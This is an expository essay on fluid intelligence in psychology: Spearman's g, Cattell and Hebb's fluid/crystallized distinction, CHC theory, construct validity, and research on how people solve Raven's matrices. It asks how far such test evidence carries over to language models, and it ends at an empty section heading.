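# Fluid intelligence in people and in language models: what the tests measure and whether they transfer

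## What fluid intelligence is and how psychologists infer it

Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning when stored knowledge does not give the answer. Psychologists distinguish it from crystallized intelligence (Gc), the knowledge and skill that people acquire through learning and culture, such as vocabulary. In a typical Gf test, people find the missing figure in a patterned grid or the next number in a series, while in a typical Gc test they define words. Psychologists infer that people have high fluid intelligence when they do well on kinds of puzzles they have not seen before. Researchers now give language models the same tests, but it is not obvious what they can conclude from a good score. That depends on how the inference works for people, which psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

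A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. When someone types in a question (the prompt), the program computes an answer from the prompt and the weights, which normally stay fixed after training. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems, so that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

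### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even subjects with little in common. Later researchers found that scores on almost all pairs of mental tests are positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, gives the example of PISA, the OECD's international school tests, where scores in mathematics, verbal skills, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. Most pairs of psychological tests correlate more weakly.

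Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one thing that all the tests share, plus something peculiar to itself. He called the shared part g, the general factor. The idea fits on one line:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a quantity that varies between people and that nobody measures directly. The loading is how strongly a particular test's score depends on the factor, and is usually between 0 and 1 for ability tests. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, such as a skill that only this test needs or luck on the day.

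Suppose test A has a loading of 0.8 and test B a loading of 0.7, and the factor and both sets of scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The correlation between A and B is then the average, across people, of the two scores multiplied together. Multiplying out gives 0.56 × factor², plus three terms that each contain a remainder. Under the model's assumptions, the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so those three terms average zero, while factor² averages 1. The two tests should therefore have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

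In practice researchers know the correlations and have to work out the loadings. If a third test, C, has a loading of 0.6, they will observe correlations of 0.56 between A and B, 0.48 between A and C, and 0.42 between B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, and the square root of that is 0.8, the loading of A. This kind of calculation is called factor analysis, and it is usually done on many tests at once. Three tests will almost always fit a single factor. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, so the one-factor model can turn out to be wrong.

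Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the factor, here 64 per cent for A and 49 per cent for B. Kyllonen puts the general factor's share at 30 to 70 per cent for any given test, which corresponds to loadings of roughly 0.55 to 0.84. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, put it at about half for individual domains of ability. These figures describe differences between people, not what goes on in one person's head. Researchers who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about whether the factor stands for anything and, if so, what.

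### Fluid and crystallized ability

In 1943 Raymond Cattell, who had been trying to build an intelligence test free of cultural influence, proposed that adults have two kinds of ability. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces his definitions. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that fluid ability originally built up but that no longer require insight. In a 1941 letter, Cattell compared these habits to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once reached.

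These definitions depend on how someone arrives at an answer, and many questions can be answered either way. John Horn, Cattell's student, illustrated this with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds x shoes to the 100 − x shoes on the others, and gets 100. A boy too young for algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, and get the same answer. A marker who sees only the answer cannot tell which ability produced it. Testers who want to measure Gf therefore look for problems for which school teaches no ready method.

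Some of the early evidence for the division came from brain surgery. In the late 1930s the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal after surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop their epileptic seizures. One man, eight years after an operation on his right temporal lobe, scored about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests and below the mean on tests with blocks and mazes. Another scored higher on the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test of the time, after losing both frontal lobes than he had before. Hebb also found that brain damage in adulthood could spare vocabulary, while damage at birth lowered both verbal and non-verbal ability. He inferred that people need intellectual power to acquire a way of thinking but may keep that way of thinking after losing some of the power. He named the power intelligence A and its lasting products intelligence B,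 and said that adult intelligence might partly consist of "a store of solutions" to common problems. A few surgical cases are weak evidence for a general theory, but they showed that a person can score high on one kind of test despite a serious loss on another.

Hebb presented this theory at the meeting of the American Psychological Association in September 1941, which Cattell attended. Later that month Cattell sent him a draft of the fluid and crystallized theory, and Hebb replied that it duplicated his own. After some uncomfortable letters, Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two thirds of it and acknowledged this in the published paper. Brown concludes that the idea was Hebb's and that Cattell renamed it. Horn later defended Cattell's originality, arguing that Hebb's intelligence A was a physiological potential that no behaviour could measure, whereas Cattell had tied both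 of his abilities to specific kinds of behaviour.

### Age curves and the IQ scale

Age differences in test scores gave psychologists another reason to separate the two abilities. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* describes an early study in which Jones and Conrad gave the Army Alpha, a set of tests from the First World War, to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Age made only a small difference to scores on general information and on synonyms and antonyms, but a larger difference to scores on number series and verbal analogies.

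Modern scoring tends to hide this pattern. Test publishers convert raw scores to the IQ scale, which sets the average of a reference group at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 115 is thus one standard deviation above the average, higher than about 84 per cent of the group, and an IQ of 130 is higher than about 98 per cent. An IQ therefore shows only how a person compares with the reference group. Since that group usually consists of people of the same age, a 75-year-old with an IQ of 100 may have solved far fewer problems than a 30-year-old with the same IQ.

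*Cognitive Aging Revisited*, an analysis of the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, avoids this problem by scoring eleven age groups, from 20 to 90, against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. Verbal comprehension peaks between 45 and 54, stays fairly level into the early seventies and drops sharply around 80. Processing speed declines steadily from the youngest adults onwards.

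Comparisons like this one are between people of different generations, who had different schooling and different lives. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid that problem. Lövdén and colleagues report that these studies also show fluid abilities declining from middle age or earlier, at an accelerating rate, while crystallized abilities rise through middle age. However, they use "fluid" broadly to cover speed and memory as well as reasoning, which affects the size of the decline. Most tests of Gf have a time limit, and Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) point out in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* that an older person may lose points through slowness alone. They cite a 1936 study in which Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults and found that scores fell more steeply with age on the timed tests than on the untimed ones.

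The average curves for Gf and Gc diverge with age, which is good evidence that they are different things. There is also evidence against this, since people who lose more than their peers on one ability tend to lose more on the others. According to Lövdén and colleagues, about two thirds of the variation in such changes is common to the different abilities. The two findings are compatible, because the first is about averages and the second is about which people change most. But they do not rule out a single ageing process that affects some tests more than others.

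### Investment theory

Cattell also proposed what psychologists call investment theory, which holds that people develop crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn. How much they learn also depends on time, interest, memory and opportunity, so two people with equal Gf can end up with quite different Gc. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* reports a suggestion by Kvist and Gustafsson that children from better-off families have more opportunities to use their fluid ability. The theory explains why Gf and Gc correlate at any given age. It also predicts that people with higher Gf now will gain more Gc later, which researchers can test.

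The evidence for Cattell's theory is mixed. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave a matrix test and a vocabulary test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those who began with higher matrix scores gained more vocabulary, as Cattell would have expected, but those who began with larger vocabularies also gained more in matrix reasoning, which his theory does not predict. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the data much better than one in which only reasoning influenced vocabulary, and better than one in which a general factor drove both. Kievit and colleagues read this as support for mutualism, the view that abilities help one another to grow.

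Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart, and found that earlier Gf did not significantly predict the change in Gc. They also reviewed eight earlier longitudinal studies. Most of those that tested this link had found a positive effect and one had found a negative effect, and Scherrer and colleagues judged the evidence for the theory as a whole largely inconclusive. Their own null result is only weak evidence against Cattell's theory, because a year is a short time for knowledge to accumulate. The study by Kievit and colleagues is limited in a different way, because it measured each ability with a single test.

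If the influence of vocabulary on reasoning holds up, it complicates the usual view that Gf precedes learning. Lövdén and colleagues also conclude that additional education raises cognitive ability. Even if a test of fluid reasoning contains nothing taught in school, it may favour people whose learning has made them better at reasoning.

### Horn, Carroll and the CHC model

Psychologists soon found that two abilities were not enough. Louis Thurstone had already given college students a wide range of tests in 1938 and extracted seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization, perceptual speed and reasoning. Others later showed that Thurstone and Spearman could both be right, although Thurstone's results had seemed to refute Spearman's theory. The narrow factors correlate with one another, and a second factor analysis of those factors yields broader ones. A score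 can therefore depend on a general ability, a broad group ability and something specific to the test.

In 1963 Cattell returned to his division between Gf and Gc with a study he called a critical experiment, and in 1966 he and Horn described the two alongside several other broad abilities. Horn eventually extended the list to eight broad abilities spanning some 80 narrow ones. The eight included short-term memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. John Carroll developed his scheme by reanalysing 460 existing sets of test correlations. Published in 1993, it has three levels, or strata, with g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and the narrow abilities at the bottom. Fluid intelligence is one of the eight, and it covers step-by-step deductive reasoning, induction, quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning. Matrix problems fall under induction. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll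 (CHC) model combines Horn's and Carroll's schemes, and most of the widely used intelligence tests now draw on it.

The merger obscured a disagreement between Carroll, who thought the evidence for g overwhelming, and Horn, who never accepted it. Kyllonen lists other criticisms of CHC theory: it recognises more abilities than the data justify, much of the evidence comes from one commercial test battery, and the broad abilities overlap so heavily that the general factor often explains more of a score than they do. Carroll also relied partly on his judgement to group the factors. Johnson, who helped to develop a rival model that fits some data slightly better, warned against reading much into such comparisons, since "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it".

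Researchers disagree about whether fluid intelligence (Gf) differs from g. Kyllonen describes the two as identical or close to it. Ghisletta and Lecerf report that opponents of Cattell's theory make the same argument and add that Gc would then explain little more about how people differ. The theory's defenders reply that models with several factors describe the correlations better than a single g does, and the age curves also support their view. The answer matters to anyone who uses a matrix test. If Gf is nearly the same as g, a person's score on one set of abstract puzzles is informative about almost every other mental test they might take, and employers or researchers can use the puzzles as a shortcut. The score supports a narrower claim if Gf is only one of eight or ten broad abilities.

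### From a score to a construct

Fluid intelligence, like anxiety, is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to justify such an inference. It describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and Cronbach and Meehl had no reason in 1955 to consider other test-takers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. Psychologists need this evidence when they have no agreed measure to check the test against. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales against sales figures, but there is no independent measure of a person's fluid intelligence.

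A test must first be reliable, which means that it gives consistent results. Kievit and colleagues report that the two halves of their matrix reasoning test correlate at 0.90 and the two halves of their vocabulary test at 0.92. Scores can also be consistent over decades. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80. However, reliability alone does not establish what a test measures. Suppose that, in the factor model, a matrix test with a reliability of 0.90 has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. The factor then accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in scores, and chance accounts for 10 per cent. The other 41 per cent is consistent but unrelated to the factor, and might reflect practice with diagrams.

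In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But X also correlates with other people's ratings of tenseness and with how badly a person thinks under electric shock, and it hardly correlates with social class or career aims. Together, these results make the ambition explanation hard to maintain. Confidence in an interpretation comes from a web of predicted relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and from the failure of rival explanations, rather than from any single result.

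Several findings already mentioned belong to the network around fluid intelligence, and each makes it more reasonable to read a person's matrix score as a measure of Gf. Tests of fluid intelligence correlate with one another, scores on them fall earlier in adult life than vocabulary does, and brain damage in adulthood can lower them while vocabulary survives. Few of these findings carry over to a language model. A model does not age from 20 to 80, and researchers can correlate tests only after assembling a population of test-takers. Much of the evidence that supports this reading of the score in people is therefore missing for models unless someone supplies a substitute.

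Cronbach and Meehl also observe that people who attach different theories to a word cannot validate a test for one another. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it fails. Similarly, someone who uses "fluid intelligence" to mean any capacity to solve new problems, whatever the mechanism, will ask for different evidence than someone who means the process people use to solve them.

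Two of the kinds of evidence they recommend bear on both readings. The first is the effect of coaching, on which they follow the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, its validity is poor. The second is observation of people as they work on the items. For instance, students' errors on a test of mathematical competence may come from misreading the questions, in which case a low score means something quite different from what the test's name suggests.

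## How people solve matrix problems

Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with matrix problems, in which people fill the missing cell of a grid by finding the rules that govern its rows and columns. John Raven designed the best-known set, Raven's Progressive Matrices. He was a student of Spearman, who thought that general intelligence involved the "eduction of relations", or working out how things relate to one another. *PsycAssist* lists three current forms: a coloured one with 36 items for children and the elderly, a standard one with 60, and an advanced one with 48 for adolescents and adults. Most research on how people solve the items uses the advanced form, which *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* describes as a way to spread out the scores of the top 20 per cent of the population.

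The advanced items all have the same format but differ greatly in difficulty. *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (Little, Lewandowsky and Craig, 2014) reports that more than 90 per cent of people solve the easy items at the start and fewer than 10 per cent solve the hardest ones at the end. Psychologists have tried to explain why some items are harder than others and why some people are better at solving them.

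### A worked example

The grid below is an invented item in the style of Raven's test, with words in place of drawings. Each cell contains one large shape and some short bars.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, 1 bar | square, 2 bars | triangle, 3 bars |
| Row 2 | triangle, 2 bars | circle, 3 bars | square, 4 bars |
| Row 3 | square, 3 bars | triangle, 4 bars | ? |

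A solver first encodes the cells by noting what each one contains, then decides which parts of neighbouring cells correspond. If one cell contains bars and a circle and the next contains bars and a square, the solver matches the bars because they look alike. The solver can then pair the circle with the square because nothing else remains.

Comparing the paired parts suggests the rules. The number of bars goes up by one from each cell to the next. The solver has to remember this, and that the shapes are still unexplained, while looking for a second rule. The row contains one circle, one square and one triangle, with no progression from one shape to the next.

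The second row has the same three shapes in a different order and starts with two bars, so the solver has to generalize the rules. Each row has one of each shape, and the number of bars increases by one from cell to cell, whatever number the row starts with. In the third row, the first two cells have three and four bars, and their shapes are a square and a triangle, so the answer is a circle with five bars.

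Raven's test offers eight possible answers, and some of the wrong ones satisfy part of the pattern. A solver who finds the rule for the bars but misses the rule for the shapes might choose a triangle with five bars. If three of the eight options had five bars, that person would still have a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly by guessing among those three.

### Rules, eye movements and two programs

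*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) gives an account of these steps that psychologists still argue about. The paper reports that five types of rule cover almost all the items in the advanced test.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same | All three shapes are striped |
| Pairwise progression | A quantity goes up or down by steps | One bar, two bars, three bars |
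| Addition or subtraction | Two cells combine to give the third | A cross and a circle, then both together |
| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each | Circle, square, triangle |
| Distribution of two values | A part appears in exactly two of the three cells | A cross in the first and third cells only |

In their first experiment, 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University solved 34 items while thinking aloud, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The students got 31 per cent of the items wrong on average. Items with more rules were harder, and the number of rules, not counting constant ones, accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in error rates between items. Students missed 6 per cent of items with a single progression rule, but 66 per cent of those with three distribution-of-three rules.

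The eye movements showed that everyone worked in small steps. Students looked back and forth between two cells, scanned the whole row, and then repeated this. On items with one, two and three distribution-of-three rules, they scanned a row or column about 7, 11 and 25 times and made about 2, 6 and 16 back-and-forth comparisons, but each comparison stayed the same length. The students also named the rules one at a time. On two-rule items they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later, while on three-rule items the gap was about 24 seconds. It seems that people solve complicated items by repeating a simple operation more often, and that each rule takes longer to find when an item has more rules.

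Some errors came from pairing the wrong parts. One hard item has rectangles, curves and straight lines in every row. Its rules apply to all the horizontal figures together and to all the vertical ones together, but the natural first guess is that rectangles, curves and lines each follow their own rule. On items with misleading cues like this, 74 per cent of the errors came with comments showing that the student had paired the wrong parts or could not tell which ones went together.

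Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two computer programs to test whether the steps they had inferred were enough to solve the items. Both programs consist of if-then instructions that act on a temporary store. Neither can process a picture, so the researchers typed in a description of each cell. They argued that this mattered little, because students had no trouble seeing the figures and Raven scores correlate highly with scores on verbal and number-series tests. Researchers who give language models digit versions of matrices make a similar assumption.

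The first program, FAIRAVEN, works much like the solver in the worked example. It pairs parts that have the same name, pairs whatever is left over, compares neighbouring cells and checks the result against a stored list of rules. It solved 23 of the 34 items, which was the students' median score. FAIRAVEN has no distribution-of-two rule, and it requires a counterpart for every part in every cell, which is impossible when a part appears in only two of the three cells. It cannot try a different pairing when the first one fails. It also works on several rules at once and fails to keep track of them when an item has three or four.

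The second program, BETTERAVEN, solved 32 items, about as many as the best student. Carpenter and colleagues gave it the missing rule and allowed it to pair a part with nothing. They also added a goal monitor, a set of instructions that breaks the problem into subgoals and records which ones are complete. The monitor makes the program look for one rule at a time and go back when a guess fails.

Carpenter and colleagues removed or weakened BETTERAVEN's additions to see which ones mattered. Without the distribution-of-two rule, the program solved 9 fewer items and fell to FAIRAVEN's level. In other trials, they made rules and goals share limited space in the temporary store. The program solved 11 fewer items than before when the store had room for only three rules before goals began to drop out, 8 fewer when it had room for four, and 4 fewer when it had room for five. They concluded that people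 differ mainly in how well they form abstract relations and manage goals.

A further experiment supported the claim about goals. In it, 45 students worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The students had learned a strategy beforehand, but they still had to keep track of a growing number of subgoals. Their errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test. Among the 34 students who scored 20 or more on Raven's test, the correlation was 0.57.

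The programs show that these steps are enough to solve the items, but not that people take them. FAIRAVEN got none of the easier items wrong and 90 per cent of the harder ones, while students near the median got 17 and 70 per cent wrong. Both programs also start with a list of the possible rules, whereas a person who has never met such problems first has to work out what a rule might be, as Lösche (2016) points out in *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning*. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged this difference, but said that all their students had correctly described most of the rule types on at least some items. They thought students differed less in knowing the rules than in spotting a rule among others. The exception was the distribution-of-two rule, which some students did not seem to know.

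Low scorers tend to look at the answer options early and cross out the unlikely ones, while high scorers construct the answer first and then look for it. The choice of strategy affects what the score measures. Carpenter and colleagues describe a study of 425 US Navy recruits by Larson, Alderton and Kaupp, in which low scorers' results on Raven's test hardly correlated with their results on a broad aptitude battery (0.08). The correlation rose to 0.43 when the researchers presented the items in a training programme that discouraged such shortcuts.

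### Working memory capacity

Working memory capacity is how much a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. People need it to keep track of rules and goals, so it may be what limits them on matrix problems. One common measure is operation span, in which people check whether equations such as 4 + 3 = 7 are correct, see a letter after each one, and then try to recall all the letters in order.

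Psychologists agree that capacity and fluid intelligence are related, but in 2005 three groups published different estimates of the correlation. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle pooled earlier studies and, as Lösche reports, found an average correlation of about 0.50, which means that the two share about a quarter of their variation. Kane, Hambrick and Conway objected that the two share about half, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Oberauer and colleagues gave a still higher estimate. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, cites them for an upper figure of three quarters, or a correlation of about 0.87.

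Most of the disagreement is about measurement. Ackerman and his co-authors averaged correlations between individual tests, whose scores are partly chance. If two abilities correlate at 0.7 and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the scores will correlate at only 0.7 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.52. Each test also depends on skills specific to it, such as checking sums quickly. The other two groups used factor analysis on several tests of each ability, which separates out chance and test-specific skills. In Little and colleagues' data on 126 people, operation span alone correlated at 0.36 with scores on Raven's advanced test, but an average of four memory tasks correlated at 0.56.

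The higher estimates may be too high for other reasons. Chuderski points out that motivation, anxiety and testing conditions can affect scores for both fluid intelligence and working memory. In one study, he and Jastrzębski found a correlation of 0.94 between the two factors, which fell to 0.74 when they controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. Time limits may inflate the estimates even more. When Chuderski gave people two intelligence tests with strict time limits, all of the variation the tests shared overlapped with working memory. With virtually unlimited time, the overlap was 36 per cent.

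A high correlation between working memory capacity and matrix scores would not show what people use the capacity for. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that it holds rules and goals, it should matter most on the items with the most rules. Wiley and colleagues tested this in 2011 by correlating operation span, a measure of working memory capacity, with success on each of the 36 main items in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The correlation did not increase from the easy items to the hard ones, and other researchers had similar results.

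Little and colleagues argued that a single memory test was too imprecise to show that memory scores correlate more strongly with success on harder matrix items. In their simulated data, the correlations for individual items barely rose with difficulty when the overall correlation between memory and matrix scores was only 0.3, but rose clearly when it was higher. In their own data, the rise was significant for the average of the four memory tasks but not for operation span alone.

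The simulation answers an objection to the capacity account but adds little support for it, because the simulated test-takers had no rules or goals to remember and their data still showed the pattern. When nearly everyone solves an item, success on it cannot correlate strongly with anything, so a high overall correlation has to come from the harder items. Little and colleagues provide better support in a second analysis, which used a statistical method that can handle very easy and very hard items. Capacity still made more difference on later items and on items with more rules.

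### Discovering the rules

People have to find the rule themselves in matrix problems, whereas memory tests come with exact instructions. Some psychologists have therefore investigated whether the main difficulty of matrix problems is rule induction, which is working out a general rule from a few examples.

Wiley and colleagues noticed that the rules in Raven's test repeat. They picked out the 11 items that use a rule or combination of rules for the first time, and found that success on these correlated more strongly with operation span than success on the other items did. They suggested that rules from earlier items distract people when an item needs a new one, and that people with more working memory capacity find the new rule more easily because they are better at ignoring the old ones.

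Later results have mostly gone against this. Harrison, Shipstead and Engle wrote pairs of items with the same rules and presented one directly after the other. Memory correlated more strongly with success on the second item, where the rules were familiar. They suggested that people with more memory capacity are better at recalling how they solved the previous problem. Little and colleagues also did not find that memory mattered more on items with new rules. They tested statistically only whether those items were harder, but the correlations for individual items did not show the effect either.

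Lösche, Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn tried a more direct approach and taught people the rules in advance. If memory helps people mainly to discover rules, it should matter less once they know them. In the first experiment, 644 German pupils with an average age of 12 took 26 items from the advanced test. Half saw a standard introduction, and the other half saw a video that explained five rules under simple names such as "progress" and "one of each". The pupils who were taught the rules solved 11.9 items on average, compared with 9.6 for the others. Contrary to the prediction, memory correlated more strongly with the matrix score among those taught the rules (0.62) than among the others (0.46).

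A third experiment, with 393 pupils, gave almost the same result, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.42. In the second experiment, with 366 pupils, the correlation was 0.68 in both groups. But random assignment had left the groups unequal on some of the memory tasks, and the pupils had worked in cramped rooms where they could see one another's screens.

One interpretation is that discovering rules depends on something other than memory. When pupils no longer have to discover the rules, they mostly have to keep track of information, and memory predicts that better. If so, a separate test of rule discovery should predict matrix scores less well once pupils know the rules. But in Lösche's second experiment, pupils had to work out how a coloured dot was moving and predict where it would appear next, and their performance correlated with matrix scores at 0.57 in both groups. That may be because the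 dot task also requires a good deal of memory.

Eye tracking in a fourth experiment suggested another explanation. People who knew the rules were more likely to construct the answer before looking at the options, which is more effective but requires holding more in mind. Teaching the rules may have both removed a step and changed how people worked.

Chuderski concludes from these studies that rule discovery hardly matters for measuring fluid intelligence. He also cites a study by Carlstedt, Gustafsson and Ullstadius, who gave people three reasoning tests either one after another or with the items mixed together. Mixing the items should make the rules harder to discover, but the tests had higher loadings on the general factor when people took them one after another.

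This conclusion is about how well a test ranks people, not about whether rule discovery affects how many items they solve. The pupils who learned the rules did solve about two more items, but they still got more than half wrong. Some had probably forgotten some of the rules, since pupils in the third experiment recalled an average of only 2.8 of the five. But knowing the rules is clearly not enough to solve the items.

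### Binding things to their roles

Chuderski thinks both explanations overlook something simpler. To represent a relation, a person has to keep track of which thing plays which role. In "Tom gave Ann a cat", Tom is the giver, Ann the recipient and the cat the gift, and someone who remembers all three but mixes up their roles no longer knows who gave what to whom. Psychologists call the link between a thing and its role a binding. In the worked example, the solver has to keep three bars bound to the triangle in the first row and to the circle in the second. Chuderski proposes that people differ in fluid intelligence mainly because some can maintain bindings more accurately and for longer than others.

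His main evidence comes from simplifying a reasoning task in steps. In the full version, people saw three pairs, such as A > B, C < B and C > D, and had to work out the order of all four letters. Their scores correlated at 0.55 with fluid intelligence. In an easier version they only had to recognise one of the pairs with its letters reversed, and the correlation was 0.67. When they only had to recognise a pair exactly as shown, such as A > B rather than A < B, it was 0.58. Matching strings such as A/B and A\B still gave 0.46. The correlation disappeared only when people compared pairs of letters with no sign between them. Most of these versions require no reasoning in the ordinary sense, but all the ones that correlate require people to connect the letters with a sign.

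In a later study, Jastrzębski, Ociepka and Chuderski gave people several simple tasks of this kind along with standard tests, including Raven's. A factor based on the simple tasks shared over 90 per cent of its variance with a factor based on the standard tests. In one simple task, people watched a changing grid for a line of three different symbols. They had no rule to discover, and little to remember because everything stayed on the screen.

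Chuderski also suggests why binding might be difficult for the brain. In some computer models of the brain, nerve cells that represent a thing and its role fire together, while those for other pairs fire at slightly different moments. This timing may become unstable with three or more bindings. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and researchers cannot yet directly observe how the brain represents relations.

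The strong correlations show only that people who do well on simple tasks also tend to do well on difficult ones. Chuderski himself warns that a correlation between a memory task and an intelligence test does not prove that one causes the other, and the same applies here. Evidence suggests that combining relations matters as well as maintaining them. When Duncan and colleagues redesigned a reasoning test in 2017 so that people could deal with each rule separately, even people with low IQs could do it. Chuderski accepts that maintaining and combining relations probably both contribute.

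### Solvers with different memory limits

The three explanations make different predictions about a solver without human memory limits, such as a computer program that can store every cell and every intermediate result.

If people fail because they run out of working memory, a program without that limit should do about as well on items with four rules as on items with one, provided that it can recognise each rule. BETTERAVEN did so until its designers restricted its memory. A program that made more errors as the number of rules increased would have some limit, though the cause might be quite different from the one in people.

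A program that could not come up with the right rule would fail on every item that used it, as FAIRAVEN did with the distribution-of-two rule. Extra memory would not help, but giving it the rule should improve its score sharply. A program can also solve the items without discovering any rules. Five types of rule cover almost the whole test, and BETTERAVEN, which already had them, got a high score by recognising which ones applied.

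Difficulty with binding should produce another kind of error. A program might find both rules in the worked example but still answer with a circle and four bars, because it combined the correct shape with the number from a neighbouring cell. Storing more information would not prevent such errors, which should also appear in much simpler tasks, such as telling A > B from A < B.

All three explanations come mainly from research on why some people do better than others, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that this kind of research can miss abilities that everyone has. All of their students split the figures into parts and compared them two at a time, so these steps explained little of the difference between high and low scorers. A program might be unable to do one of these steps, and would then fail for a reason that rarely explains why one person scores lower than another.

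## What correlations between test scores show, in people and in models

Psychologists treat scores on matrix tests as a measure of fluid intelligence (Gf) partly because they correlate with scores on other reasoning tests. Some argue from the same kind of evidence that Gf is identical to the general factor, g. Since 2023 researchers have also computed correlations between language models' test scores, and most have found a general factor that looks stronger than the one in people. This finding is hard to interpret because a general ability is only one of several possible causes of a general factor.

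### When Gf and g coincide

In the early 1980s the psychologists Undheim and Gustafsson pointed out that Spearman had described g in much the same way as Horn and Cattell later described Gf. Gustafsson checked this with a two-stage factor analysis, in which individual tests load on broad factors such as Gf and Gc, and the broad factors load on g. Gf loaded 1.00 on g in a series of data sets. At that loading, a person's position on one factor determines their position on the other, so there is no statistical reason to treat them as two factors.

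Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, describe the support for this result as strong but not unanimous. Carroll reanalysed Gustafsson's data and did not find a perfect relation, although in his own survey Gf had a higher loading on g than any other broad ability. Horn objected that g is a mixture that depends on which tests are in the battery. Ashton and Lee gave him some support in 2005 by showing that knowledge tests load highest on the general factor when a battery contains several of them, but not when it contains only one. In 2006 Gignac concluded that knowledge tests were the best indicators of g and attributed Gustafsson's result to a flawed selection of tests. Kvist and Gustafsson reply that the batteries Gignac analysed had too few Gf tests.

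They thought that Cattell's investment theory could explain why some studies found that Gf loads perfectly on g and others did not. If people use Gf to learn everything else, it affects their scores on every kind of test and so acts as a general factor. But this holds only among people who have had similar chances to learn. A newcomer to Sweden may reason well and still know fewer Swedish words than a native speaker who reasons badly. In a group that includes both newcomers and native speakers, vocabulary depends less on past reasoning, so the loading of Gf on g should be lower.

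Kvist and Gustafsson tested this prediction on 3,570 people who had sought vocational training through Swedish employment offices and had taken some of 17 tests. They grouped the applicants by where they had gone to primary school. The European group also included people schooled in a few countries outside Europe, such as the United States and Australia.

| Loading on g | Everyone together | Schooled in Sweden | Schooled elsewhere in Europe | Schooled outside Europe |
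|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (Gf) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crystallized intelligence (Gc) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Visual processing | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Processing speed | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Within each group, the loading of Gf was statistically indistinguishable from 1. For everyone together it was clearly lower. The groups differed far more in knowledge than in reasoning: applicants schooled outside Europe averaged 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on Gc, but only 0.4 below it on Gf. (These averages assume measurement invariance, the condition that equally able people have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.)

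The applicants were not a representative sample, since 86 per cent were men, and psychologists had chosen each person's tests to suit the training course. The result also fits theories other than Cattell's. But it is good evidence that the relation between Gf and g depends on who takes the tests, because on the same 17 tests the two look identical in one group and different in another. Language models are more like the mixed group than any of the separate ones, because different developers train them on different data.

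### What a single matrix test leaves out

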